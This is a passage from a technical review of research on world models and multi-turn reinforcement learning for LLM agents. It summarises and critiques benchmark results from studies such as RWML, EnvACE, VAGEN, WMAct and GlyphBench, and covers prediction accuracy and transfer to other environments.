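A more practical approach is to train an agent to predict and see whether it acts better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, started from expert demonstrations in eight environments and used no rewards. At each step, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, tried them, and recorded what happened.

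They used these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to write the next state $s'$ when given the current state $s$ and an action $a$, by minimising

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

On a flight-booking site, for example, the model might learn to write the error message that follows an invalid date. The same model then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action and the alternatives, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

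The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, except on SearchQA, where the score measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Environment | Before training | Imitation only | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
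| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in every environment, and also with the two other models Zhang and colleagues tried. In the three environments where they then trained with RL, models that started with either method stayed ahead of those that started with imitation alone.

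Longer reasoning was a poor substitute for this experience. Forcing the untrained Llama to reason for longer raised its ALFWorld score only from 25.0 to 28.4. Doing the same with the imitation-trained version lowered its score from 80.5 to 25.8, apparently because it had learned from demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Training on explanations written without seeing the results of alternative actions also lowered the score, to 74.2. Self-reflection, which used explanations that compared real results, raised it to 85.2.

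It is less clear that the gains came from knowing the next state. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives without showing it the result of any action. This produced about half of the gain from next-state prediction on WebShop (5.8 of 11.3 points) and slightly less than half on ALFWorld (2.3 of 5.4). The training soon became unstable, so these are the best scores from before it collapsed. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing which actions to avoid.

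A later replication found almost no benefit from next-state prediction. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench. Adding next-state prediction to imitation changed the score from 82.5 to 83.1 on ALFWorld and from 43.7 to 43.3 on τ²-Bench. Their imitation-trained model on ALFWorld was considerably stronger than the original study's, which left less room for improvement.

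### Prediction before and after training

Yu and colleagues developed a different method, RWML. Their experiment is the most informative of these because it also measures prediction itself. They object that ordinary next-state training rewards a model for reproducing exact wording. In RWML, the model reasons about an action and then describes what it expects to see. A separate program converts the description and the real observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise, and RL makes successful predictions more likely. The training data come from the model's own attempts at tasks, and the method needs neither an expert nor a reward for completing the task.

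Training raised the share of 512 unseen ALFWorld examples on which the model earned the reward from 16.8% to 76.2%. On 512 τ²-Bench examples, the share rose from 18.9% to 73.8%. A model could learn to earn the reward without predicting better, so the researchers also hired two people to judge 400 predictions without knowing which model had written them. The judges accepted a prediction only if it contained all the information critical to the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench.

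Success on tasks, in percent, improved much less:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Reproducing the next state word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RL for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then RL for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict helped about as much as practising the task itself on τ²-Bench, but far less on ALFWorld. Doing both gave the best scores in the table, though it required an extra stage of training.

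The format-only version is meant to show that the gains came from learning to predict. It used the same data and training budget, but the reward checked only whether the output was well formed. This control is weaker than it seems because once all of a model's outputs are well formed, they earn the same reward and RL has nothing left to reinforce, so the training may have changed the model very little. Coin-toss rewards, by contrast, do keep changing a model. When Che and colleagues used them to train the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 11% to 30%, close to RWML's 33%. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that RWML needs a control with mismatched observations.

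After RWML, the share of invalid or wasteful actions on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%, and the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench fell from 25% to 9%. The agents may have learned to predict error messages and avoid the calls that cause them, or they may have picked up the habit of writing valid commands without predicting anything.

One published prediction shows what this training can and can't teach. An agent looking for a knife considered going to a countertop and predicted that it would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually held butter knives, which ALFWorld treats as a different object, along with forks, a spoon and other things. The model had learned what kitchen counters tend to hold, which is useful for deciding where to look first, but it couldn't have worked out what was on this one by reasoning.

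Better prediction also doesn't automatically lead to better action. When Yu and colleagues applied RWML on τ²-Bench, the older Qwen2.5-7B struggled to use what it had learned, while two Qwen3 models improved substantially. Word-for-word training can even make a model worse at acting. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which fine-tuned models that only predict reached about 99% accuracy on single steps in ALFWorld and a simulated science laboratory. Language models can therefore learn to predict these environments accurately, and the harder problem is getting an agent to use those predictions well.

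*How To Train Your World Model* (October 2026) compares an agent that acts without a world model, others that consult learned ones, and one that can query the real environment to find out what each action would do. This comparison could help show how much agents gain from better predictions. If an agent gains little from perfect predictions, improving its own predictions won't help much either.

### A model that plays its own environment

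Xu, Yao and colleagues (August 2026) went further in *EnvACE* and removed the environment from training. Their model writes a tool call, then switches roles and writes the reply the tool might return. It continues from that reply as if it were real. At the end, a program or another language model judges whether the task succeeded, and RL trains the model in both roles. The researchers call this world rehearsal.

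Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with EnvACE and tested on benchmarks with real tool responses. EnvACE raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 44.0 to 46.0 on BFCL, from 30.0 to 36.7 on τ²-Bench and from 11.4 to 16.0 on VitaBench, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking. The 4-billion-parameter model gained about a point or less on each benchmark, and its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL fell from 37.3 to 29.6.

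A further comparison on τ²-Bench shows where the 8-billion-parameter model's gain came from:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 |
| Ordinary RL (GRPO) | 31.2 |
| Rehearsal, with separate models for acting and replying | 35.5 |
| Rehearsal, with one model in both roles (EnvACE) | 36.7 |

Xu and colleagues' method gains 5.5 points over ordinary RL, and 4.3 of those remain when a different model writes the environment's replies. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the agent having learned to imitate its environment. Xu and colleagues argue that sharing one set of weights lets the acting model absorb what it learns by simulating the environment, but this could account for only the other 1.2 points.

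More importantly, Xu and colleagues never compare the rehearsed replies with what the real tools would have returned. Their training doesn't reward accuracy either. If the model writes that a booking has gone through when the real system would have refused it, the judge may count the task as a success, and RL will then reinforce the mistake. The model improved on real benchmarks, so this didn't ruin the training, but that doesn't mean the replies were accurate. The model also had help from the published rehearsal prompt, which contains the tools' specifications and can include examples of real calls and results to reuse when a new call is similar.

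Xu and colleagues also had the trained model rehearse each task before acting. It simulated two attempts, critiqued both and wrote a recommendation for the real one. In one test, they kept the acting model the same and changed only the model that wrote the simulated replies. The average score over τ²-Bench and multi-turn BFCL was 36.7 without rehearsal, 36.8 when the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the replies and 40.9 when EnvACE did. Both rehearsed versions had the same number of attempts, so this is the best evidence that EnvACE's training made the replies more useful.

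This comparison has two weaknesses. Each score comes from a single run, and the agent without rehearsal did unusually badly. It scored 31.4 on τ²-Bench and 41.9 on multi-turn BFCL, compared with 36.7 and 45.3 in the main results, where sampling was less random. Two rehearsals raised the scores to 38.0 and 43.9, so the BFCL score was still below the 45.3 achieved without rehearsal in the main results. Five rehearsals raised it to 49.5.

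The EnvACE paper's examples also involve little prediction of anything unknown. In one, EnvACE detects that a tool call has invalid parameters and repairs it. In another, it lacks the information to change a flight reservation, so it looks up the booking first. A careful reader could catch both problems from the tool specifications and instructions. Rehearsal may therefore mainly check a plan against information the model already has. That is useful, especially when an action can't be undone, but it requires much less than a model of how the environment behaves.

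### Predictions the agent writes down

VAGEN, Wang and colleagues' training method for agents that see images, rewards the agent on every turn for describing what it sees (state estimation) and predicting what will follow (transition modelling). For Sokoban, the game supplies the exact positions of the player, boxes and targets. Another language model either judges directly whether the agent's text matches these positions or extracts the positions from the text so that a program can compare them. An earlier version used software that measures how well a text fits an image, but this software was not sensitive enough to small differences in position.

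It matters to separate describing the current state from predicting the next one because an agent can fail at either alone. It may misread the picture but reason correctly about the push, or the reverse. Describing the current state was more useful for agents navigating rooms, while predicting the next state was more useful for those moving a robot arm.

On Sokoban, agents scored 0.61 when they described the board in ordinary language, 0.49 in symbols and 0.28 in coordinates. Wang and colleagues think the model couldn't read exact coordinates from an image. Ordinary language can also be vague, since "the box is to the right of the player" is true of many boards. This makes a high score from the judge hard to interpret, particularly since some agents learned stock descriptions.

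Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found a similar problem with a 2-billion-parameter model for search and mathematics. They fine-tuned it on examples in which an agent imagines the rest of its attempt before acting, and then trained it with RL. The model learned to write convincing forecasts that were often wrong, which they call the format-capability gap. Their solution is to start much earlier, by training the model at large scale on past attempts that include a summary of what happened next.

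In the final RL stage, the model also states its confidence $q$ that the plan will succeed. If $I$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this part of the reward is

$$I - (q - I)^2.$$

An agent that states 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. For a given chance of success, its average reward is highest when it states that chance honestly. The other part of the reward checks whether keywords from the forecast appear later in the attempt. This is a weaker test of prediction, because the agent controls much of what happens later. If it forecasts a search for a certain name and then runs that search, the keyword appears whether or not the agent foresaw the result. The full method beat the other kinds of training tested, but either better plans or better forecasts could explain the improvement.

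### Reading the board from the network

The clearest link between an internal model and later performance comes from much smaller networks that solve Rubik's Cubes. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write the moves that solve a scrambled cube. The cube's positions after each move never appear in the text, so the network has to track them internally. Some versions also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move.

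Probes could read the cube more accurately from the versions trained on colours. The researchers then replaced the network's internal record of the cube with the record of a different cube. These versions more often switched to a good move for the substituted cube, which shows that they relied on the record to choose moves.

They also gained more from RL, which rewarded only complete solutions. Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks per cube size that differed only in how much colour prediction they had practised. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from RL was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube but only 0.35 for the 3×3×3. It rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when Gupta and colleagues left out the networks with the least accurate probes. They argue that those networks were too weak or had unusually much room to improve, but they chose to exclude them after seeing the results, so the higher correlations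 deserve some caution. The networks with more accurate probes had also had more training, which could itself explain their larger gains. A separate comparison partly answers this objection, because networks that learned moves and colours together from the same sequences also did better than those that learned only moves.

None of these networks received further observations of the cube while solving it, so the results show that a network planning in a single pass can maintain an internal model and benefit from it. They support the idea that world models are useful, but not the idea that a network needs interaction to acquire one. They also suggest limiting the share of training data used for prediction. When colour prediction and move training shared a fixed amount of data, giving about an eighth of it to prediction worked best in long training runs.

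Large language models can also track hidden states without special training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), ordinary models read long sequences generated by a random process with hidden states. Probes recovered the belief at each point, which is the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, more accurately than they recovered shuffled or random beliefs. Something like this may happen when an agent works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game within a session, but these models only read sequences and never acted. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) also finds game states that can be read from networks trained to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Altering those states changed the networks' behaviour to match. These networks are simulators, though, not agents that chose to learn the rules by playing.

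### Other explanations of internalisation

None of these probing studies compares a language model's activations before and after it practises acting in turns. No prediction experiment trains one model on entire plans and another turn by turn, then tests both on the same moves. The main evidence that interaction leads agents to internalise a model of their environment is still that agents trained with feedback can later solve puzzles without it, but at least two other explanations fit that result.

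The agent may have learned better search habits. It might compare more moves before choosing one, avoid pushing boxes against walls, or check its plan before sending it. All of these would raise its single-turn score even if it predicted each push no better than before. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary RL didn't improve most single actions, which is easier to explain by better search habits than by a much better model of the environment.

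To distinguish prediction from habit, researchers could ask both models for the result of randomly chosen moves, including ones that no sensible player would make. They could also change a rule, for example by stating in the prompt that a pushed box now slides until it hits something. A model that works out each move from the rules should predict the slide and change its plan, while one that relies on habits from the old game will probably push as before. A model that fails under the new rule may still know the old game well, so the test should include both versions. None of the experiments above changes the rules in this way.

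Alternatively, short episodes may be easier to learn from because they give RL more early successes to reinforce. This could improve an agent's habits, its predictions or both, so better predictions alone would not prove that the observations had taught it the rules. A model that practised entire plans on boards needing only two or three moves would also succeed often, but without seeing the board between moves. If it learned to predict pushes just as well, the easier practice would be enough to explain the improvement.

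## Transfer tests: harder tasks, new environments and general benchmarks

After training an agent on small Sokoban boards, researchers can test it on harder boards, in a different environment such as a simulated shop, or on an unrelated task such as a mathematics exam. Knowing exactly what happens when the player pushes a box helps only on the harder boards. A gain in the shop or on the exam has to come from more general skills, such as careful reading or planning ahead, so it is weak evidence that the agent has a good model of Sokoban.

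### Harder versions of the training task

Agents trained turn by turn usually do better on harder versions of the same task. On the harder Sokoban boards, Shu and colleagues' interactive model far outscored the one trained on entire plans. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found similar transfer in five environments, including TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items, and BabyAI, a simple grid world. They called a task hard if an untrained Qwen2.5-7B did badly on it. The table gives that model's scores on the hard test tasks.

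| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks gave between 64% and 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks gave. But an untrained model may fail a task only because it gets the commands wrong, and it can learn the commands on easy tasks. Learning commands is easier than handling a third box in Sokoban.

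*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on harder tasks than those they had trained on. In a text adventure, an agent trained on a large map with 3 objects improved by 48% on the same map with 12 objects, as much as an agent trained with 12 objects. Transfer was weaker in programming, where training on easy tasks brought gains of 4.8% on medium tasks and 3.6% on hard ones.

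Neither of these studies trained a single-pass model for comparison, so the evidence that training a model to act in turns transfers to harder tasks better than training it to produce entire plans comes mostly from Shu and colleagues' Sokoban and maze results.

### Training in one environment and testing in three others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four environments (WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld or ScienceWorld) and tested it on the other three. The original Llama almost never succeeded on WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. They therefore prepared two better starting models. One had 20 steps of RL on WebShop. The other was trained on expert demonstrations of ScienceWorld and records of a model's attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

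Each training run lasted 150 steps, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds. They averaged the scores of the last four saved versions of the model. These are the success rates for the starting model that had learned from demonstrations:

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
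| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |

With one starting model, every agent improved greatly in its own environment and got worse in all the others. With the other starting model, four of the six scores in other environments fell, and the two that rose did so by 1.5 points or less. Extending training to 300 steps for the Sokoban runs and 240 for the ScienceWorld run further lowered six of the eight scores in other environments.

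"Better generalisation" in this study therefore means a smaller loss of performance. The study is also partly about forgetting, because the starting models had already practised some of the environments later used as tests. The model with 20 steps of RL on WebShop scored 34.4% there, then dropped to about 15% after training on either ALFWorld or Sokoban. The model that had learned from demonstrations and records kept much more of its WebShop skill, losing only 4 points after Sokoban training. However, it did worse than the other model on Sokoban itself, which its preparation had not included.

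### Why some environments did less damage

Liu, Guan and colleagues link better transfer to two properties of the training environment. One is the amount of information in each state, which they estimate by counting characters. The other is the difficulty of planning, which they estimate from the average length of an attempt.

| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
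| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, and training on them did the least damage. Realism seemed to matter less. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet the agent trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0% on ScienceWorld, while the agent trained on Sokoban scored 13.0%.

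Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. The planning measure is also doubtful, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. If the starting model solved about 14% of the Sokoban puzzles, as in the main results, failures would account for 43 of the 44 steps in its average. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often the starting model failed, and it could have failed for reasons other than how far ahead it had to plan.

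An agent might also keep more of its old skills because it has learned less. The researchers used the longer Sokoban runs to test this. After 300 steps, the agent in the table had gained 68 points on Sokoban, and its average loss elsewhere had grown from 3.7 points to 4.7. WebShop training had caused the same average loss but a gain of only 29 points. Sokoban training still seems to give a better balance of gain and loss, but its loss at 150 steps was smaller partly because the researchers stopped training at that point.

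They then tested the information property directly by adding irrelevant details to half of the training attempts. For example, an agent looking for an apple might read that the wall is blue. The task, the actions and the rewards stayed the same. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one didn't change, for an average gain of 2.8 points. The largest gain was on WebShop after Sokoban training, from 15.0% to 24.8%. Fourteen of the 15 scores were still below the starting model's.

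The added text seems to help, but it makes observations more varied as well as longer. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph every time would help separate the two effects. Some additions could also give the agent practice for the test. For ALFWorld, the researchers suggest adding a monitor that shows a random WebShop page, which would remind the agent what WebShop looks like.

### Thinking during training

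Liu, Guan and colleagues also trained agents to act without writing any reasoning first. Results in the training environment were mixed, and these agents did better than the ones that reasoned first in three of seven comparisons. Elsewhere they usually did worse.

The agents trained on Sokoban from the demonstration-based starting model show the contrast most clearly:

| | With thinking | Without thinking |
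|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (training environment) | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| ALFWorld | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| WebShop | 34.0 | 25.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 13.0 | 7.8 |

The result was more extreme after training on ALFWorld, when the agent scored 30.5% on WebShop with thinking and 1.0% without it. The researchers suggest that an agent that doesn't reason learns shortcuts that work only in the environment where it trained. Thinking didn't always improve transfer, and most of the exceptions were on Sokoban. For example, an agent trained on WebShop from the same starting model scored 9.0% on Sokoban with thinking and 12.5% without it.

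The agents trained without thinking also took the tests without thinking. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before training, since a model that can't reason may be worse at an unfamiliar task. Testing the starting models without thinking would show how much. The experiment supports reasoning between actions over acting without reasoning, but it didn't include an agent that reasons once and then carries out a whole plan.

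### Studies in which other environments improved

Xi and colleagues ran a similar experiment across their five environments, with a more encouraging result. They trained two Qwen2.5 models separately on each environment, and 28 of the 40 scores in other environments rose. The average gain in those other environments was only about 3.4 points, compared with 41 points in the training environment for the larger model and 51 for the smaller one.

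The best transfer seems to have come from a shared skill. Training on SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Searching well helps on both tasks and doesn't require knowing how the shop responds.

Training on BabyAI cut the same model's WebShop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides on every turn. But the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the lists can't be the whole explanation.

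*lmgame-Bench* (2025) also reports that multi-turn training on either a small Sokoban board or a simplified Tetris improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance in other environments, but not on mathematics or database tasks.

| Test | Before training | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
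| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths), one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban roughly tripled the model's score on a two-dimensional version of Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, but did not improve its score on the text version. Better planning should have helped with both, so the model may have become better at reading layouts rather than at planning.

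These results seem to conflict with the losses that Liu, Guan and colleagues found. The starting models probably explain part of the difference, because a model that solves 7% of the WebShop tasks has little performance to lose, while Liu, Guan and colleagues' models began at 34% or 38%. But forgetting isn't inevitable, since one of Xi and colleagues' models scored 86.5 after training on WebShop and still scored 86.3 after further training on TextCraft.

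### WMAct on general benchmarks

Shu and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for interactive training. They tested models trained with WMAct on mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. These tests contain no Sokoban boards, and the models answer each question without interacting with an environment.

| Benchmark | Before training | WMAct on Sokoban | WMAct on Maze | WMAct on Taxi |
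|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 85.10 | 86.56 | 85.21 | 85.00 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 77.92 | 79.48 | 78.07 | 78.80 |
| BeyondAIME (maths) | 52.88 | 55.14 | 53.75 | 53.02 |
| HMMT25 (maths) | 63.44 | 68.49 | 65.10 | 65.57 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.91 | 62.15 | 61.68 | 61.24 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.32 | 67.14 | 67.56 | 67.70 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 67.93 | 69.60 | 68.54 | 69.14 |
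| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 72.35 | 73.14 | 72.64 | 72.71 |

Of the 24 scores after training, 23 are higher than before, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Sokoban training added 2.1 points on average, and the other two games added about one point each. Shu and colleagues attribute Sokoban's larger gain to its irreversible moves, which they say force the model to plan carefully. That is possible, but they report no repeated training runs, which would show how much these averages vary from run to run.

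The larger problem is that the table has no model trained on entire plans. Shu and colleagues attribute the gains to "thinking by doing", but without such a model we can't tell whether interaction produced the gains or any further RL would have.

A proper control would add an entire-plan model trained on the same boards, with the same token budget and reward, including WMAct's scaling for wasted moves. A third model trained with random rewards, like those Che and colleagues used, would show whether either of the others had learned anything from Sokoban. Each version would need several runs, since most of the gains are only one or two points. Shu and colleagues could do part of this with little extra work, because they already have an entire-plan model and need only test it on the eight benchmarks.

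### Games, mathematics and the choice of comparison

Researchers disagree about how far the effects of RL transfer to other tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as "actively debated". Zhai and colleagues' search agent solved the same number of mathematics problems before and after RL, while training on games has produced results ranging from large gains to none.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and a negotiation game against itself. Its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4.

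A base model has had little or no training in answering questions, so almost any suitable practice may bring out abilities it already has. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had such training, gained only 2 points. Imitation also produced more than half of Qwen3-4B-Base's larger gain. That model reached 39.7 after training on 25,000 recorded games by a 32-billion-parameter model, without playing any itself. But the records contained the stronger model's reasoning, so they may have taught more than how to play.

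Two other studies report gains from training on games. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a multimodal model trained on Snake and a rotation puzzle improved on unseen Atari games and on reasoning about pictures. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only the result of a game can't separate reasoning that transfers from tricks that work in one game. It adds a reward for abstract reasoning and reports particularly strong gains on competition mathematics.

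In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) came closer to the control that WMAct lacks by comparing game training with other RL. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same RL method. One played 100 game tasks turn by turn, one solved mathematics problems in a single response and one wrote programs in a single response. The researchers then tested all three on the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and reasoning exercises.

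| Training | Reasoning Gym, percentage correct |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04 |
| Programming | 58.98 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 |
| Games | 63.48 |

Training on mathematics produced 84% of the gain that training on games did, so most of the improvement didn't require interaction. The games model's remaining lead of 1.2 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of test problems, but it might not appear in a second training run. The lead also depended on the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer used in the table, since the mathematics model scored higher with a limit of 2,000 or 8,000.

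The comparison may also be unfair to mathematics, because the model trained on it had 100 fixed problems, while the model trained on games kept meeting new situations. The two kinds of training also differed in both subject and format, so even a large lead for games wouldn't show that taking turns caused it.

Part of the improvement may have come from shorter answers. Before training, 22.6% of the model's answers hit the 32,000-token limit, and after game training 6.5% did. Mathematics and programming training also reduced these cut-offs. The same could have happened with WMAct, which trained its models with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt.

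Game training left contest mathematics scores almost unchanged, with the average over seven AIME and HMMT contests going from 78.55 to 78.42. On the February 2025 HMMT contest, which has 30 problems, the score fell from 70.0 to 64.2. This drop is slightly larger than WMAct's gain on HMMT25, but it could still be due to chance. The model fixed slightly fewer bugs on SWE-bench Verified and slightly more on a set from SWE-Bench Pro, but neither change was conclusive.

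### Direct comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn training

A few studies compare how well single-turn and multi-turn training transfer beyond the training tasks. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training in which a student model answers a problem, receives a teacher's comments and tries again. On unfamiliar kinds of task, single-turn RL barely improved on the starting model. Multi-turn training did better, but the improvement came in later turns, after the student had received comments. The model had learned to use feedback in new settings, which is a different skill from solving new problems unaided.

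In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, multi-turn training had an advantage even when the test allowed only one attempt. The training feedback indicated only that an answer was wrong, so the model had almost nothing to learn about an environment. The result therefore fits poorly with the claim about world models. The model may have benefited from extra attempts at hard problems, or from learning not to repeat itself.

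*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for tool use. With the amount of training data controlled, Qwen3-4B scored 20.2% on the multi-turn part of BFCL after training on single-turn examples, but only 15.9% after training on multi-turn examples. The comparison used a single training run. The researchers suspect that the quality of the multi-turn examples, and how well they match the benchmark, matter more than their number. If so, multi-turn training can fail to help even on other multi-turn tasks.
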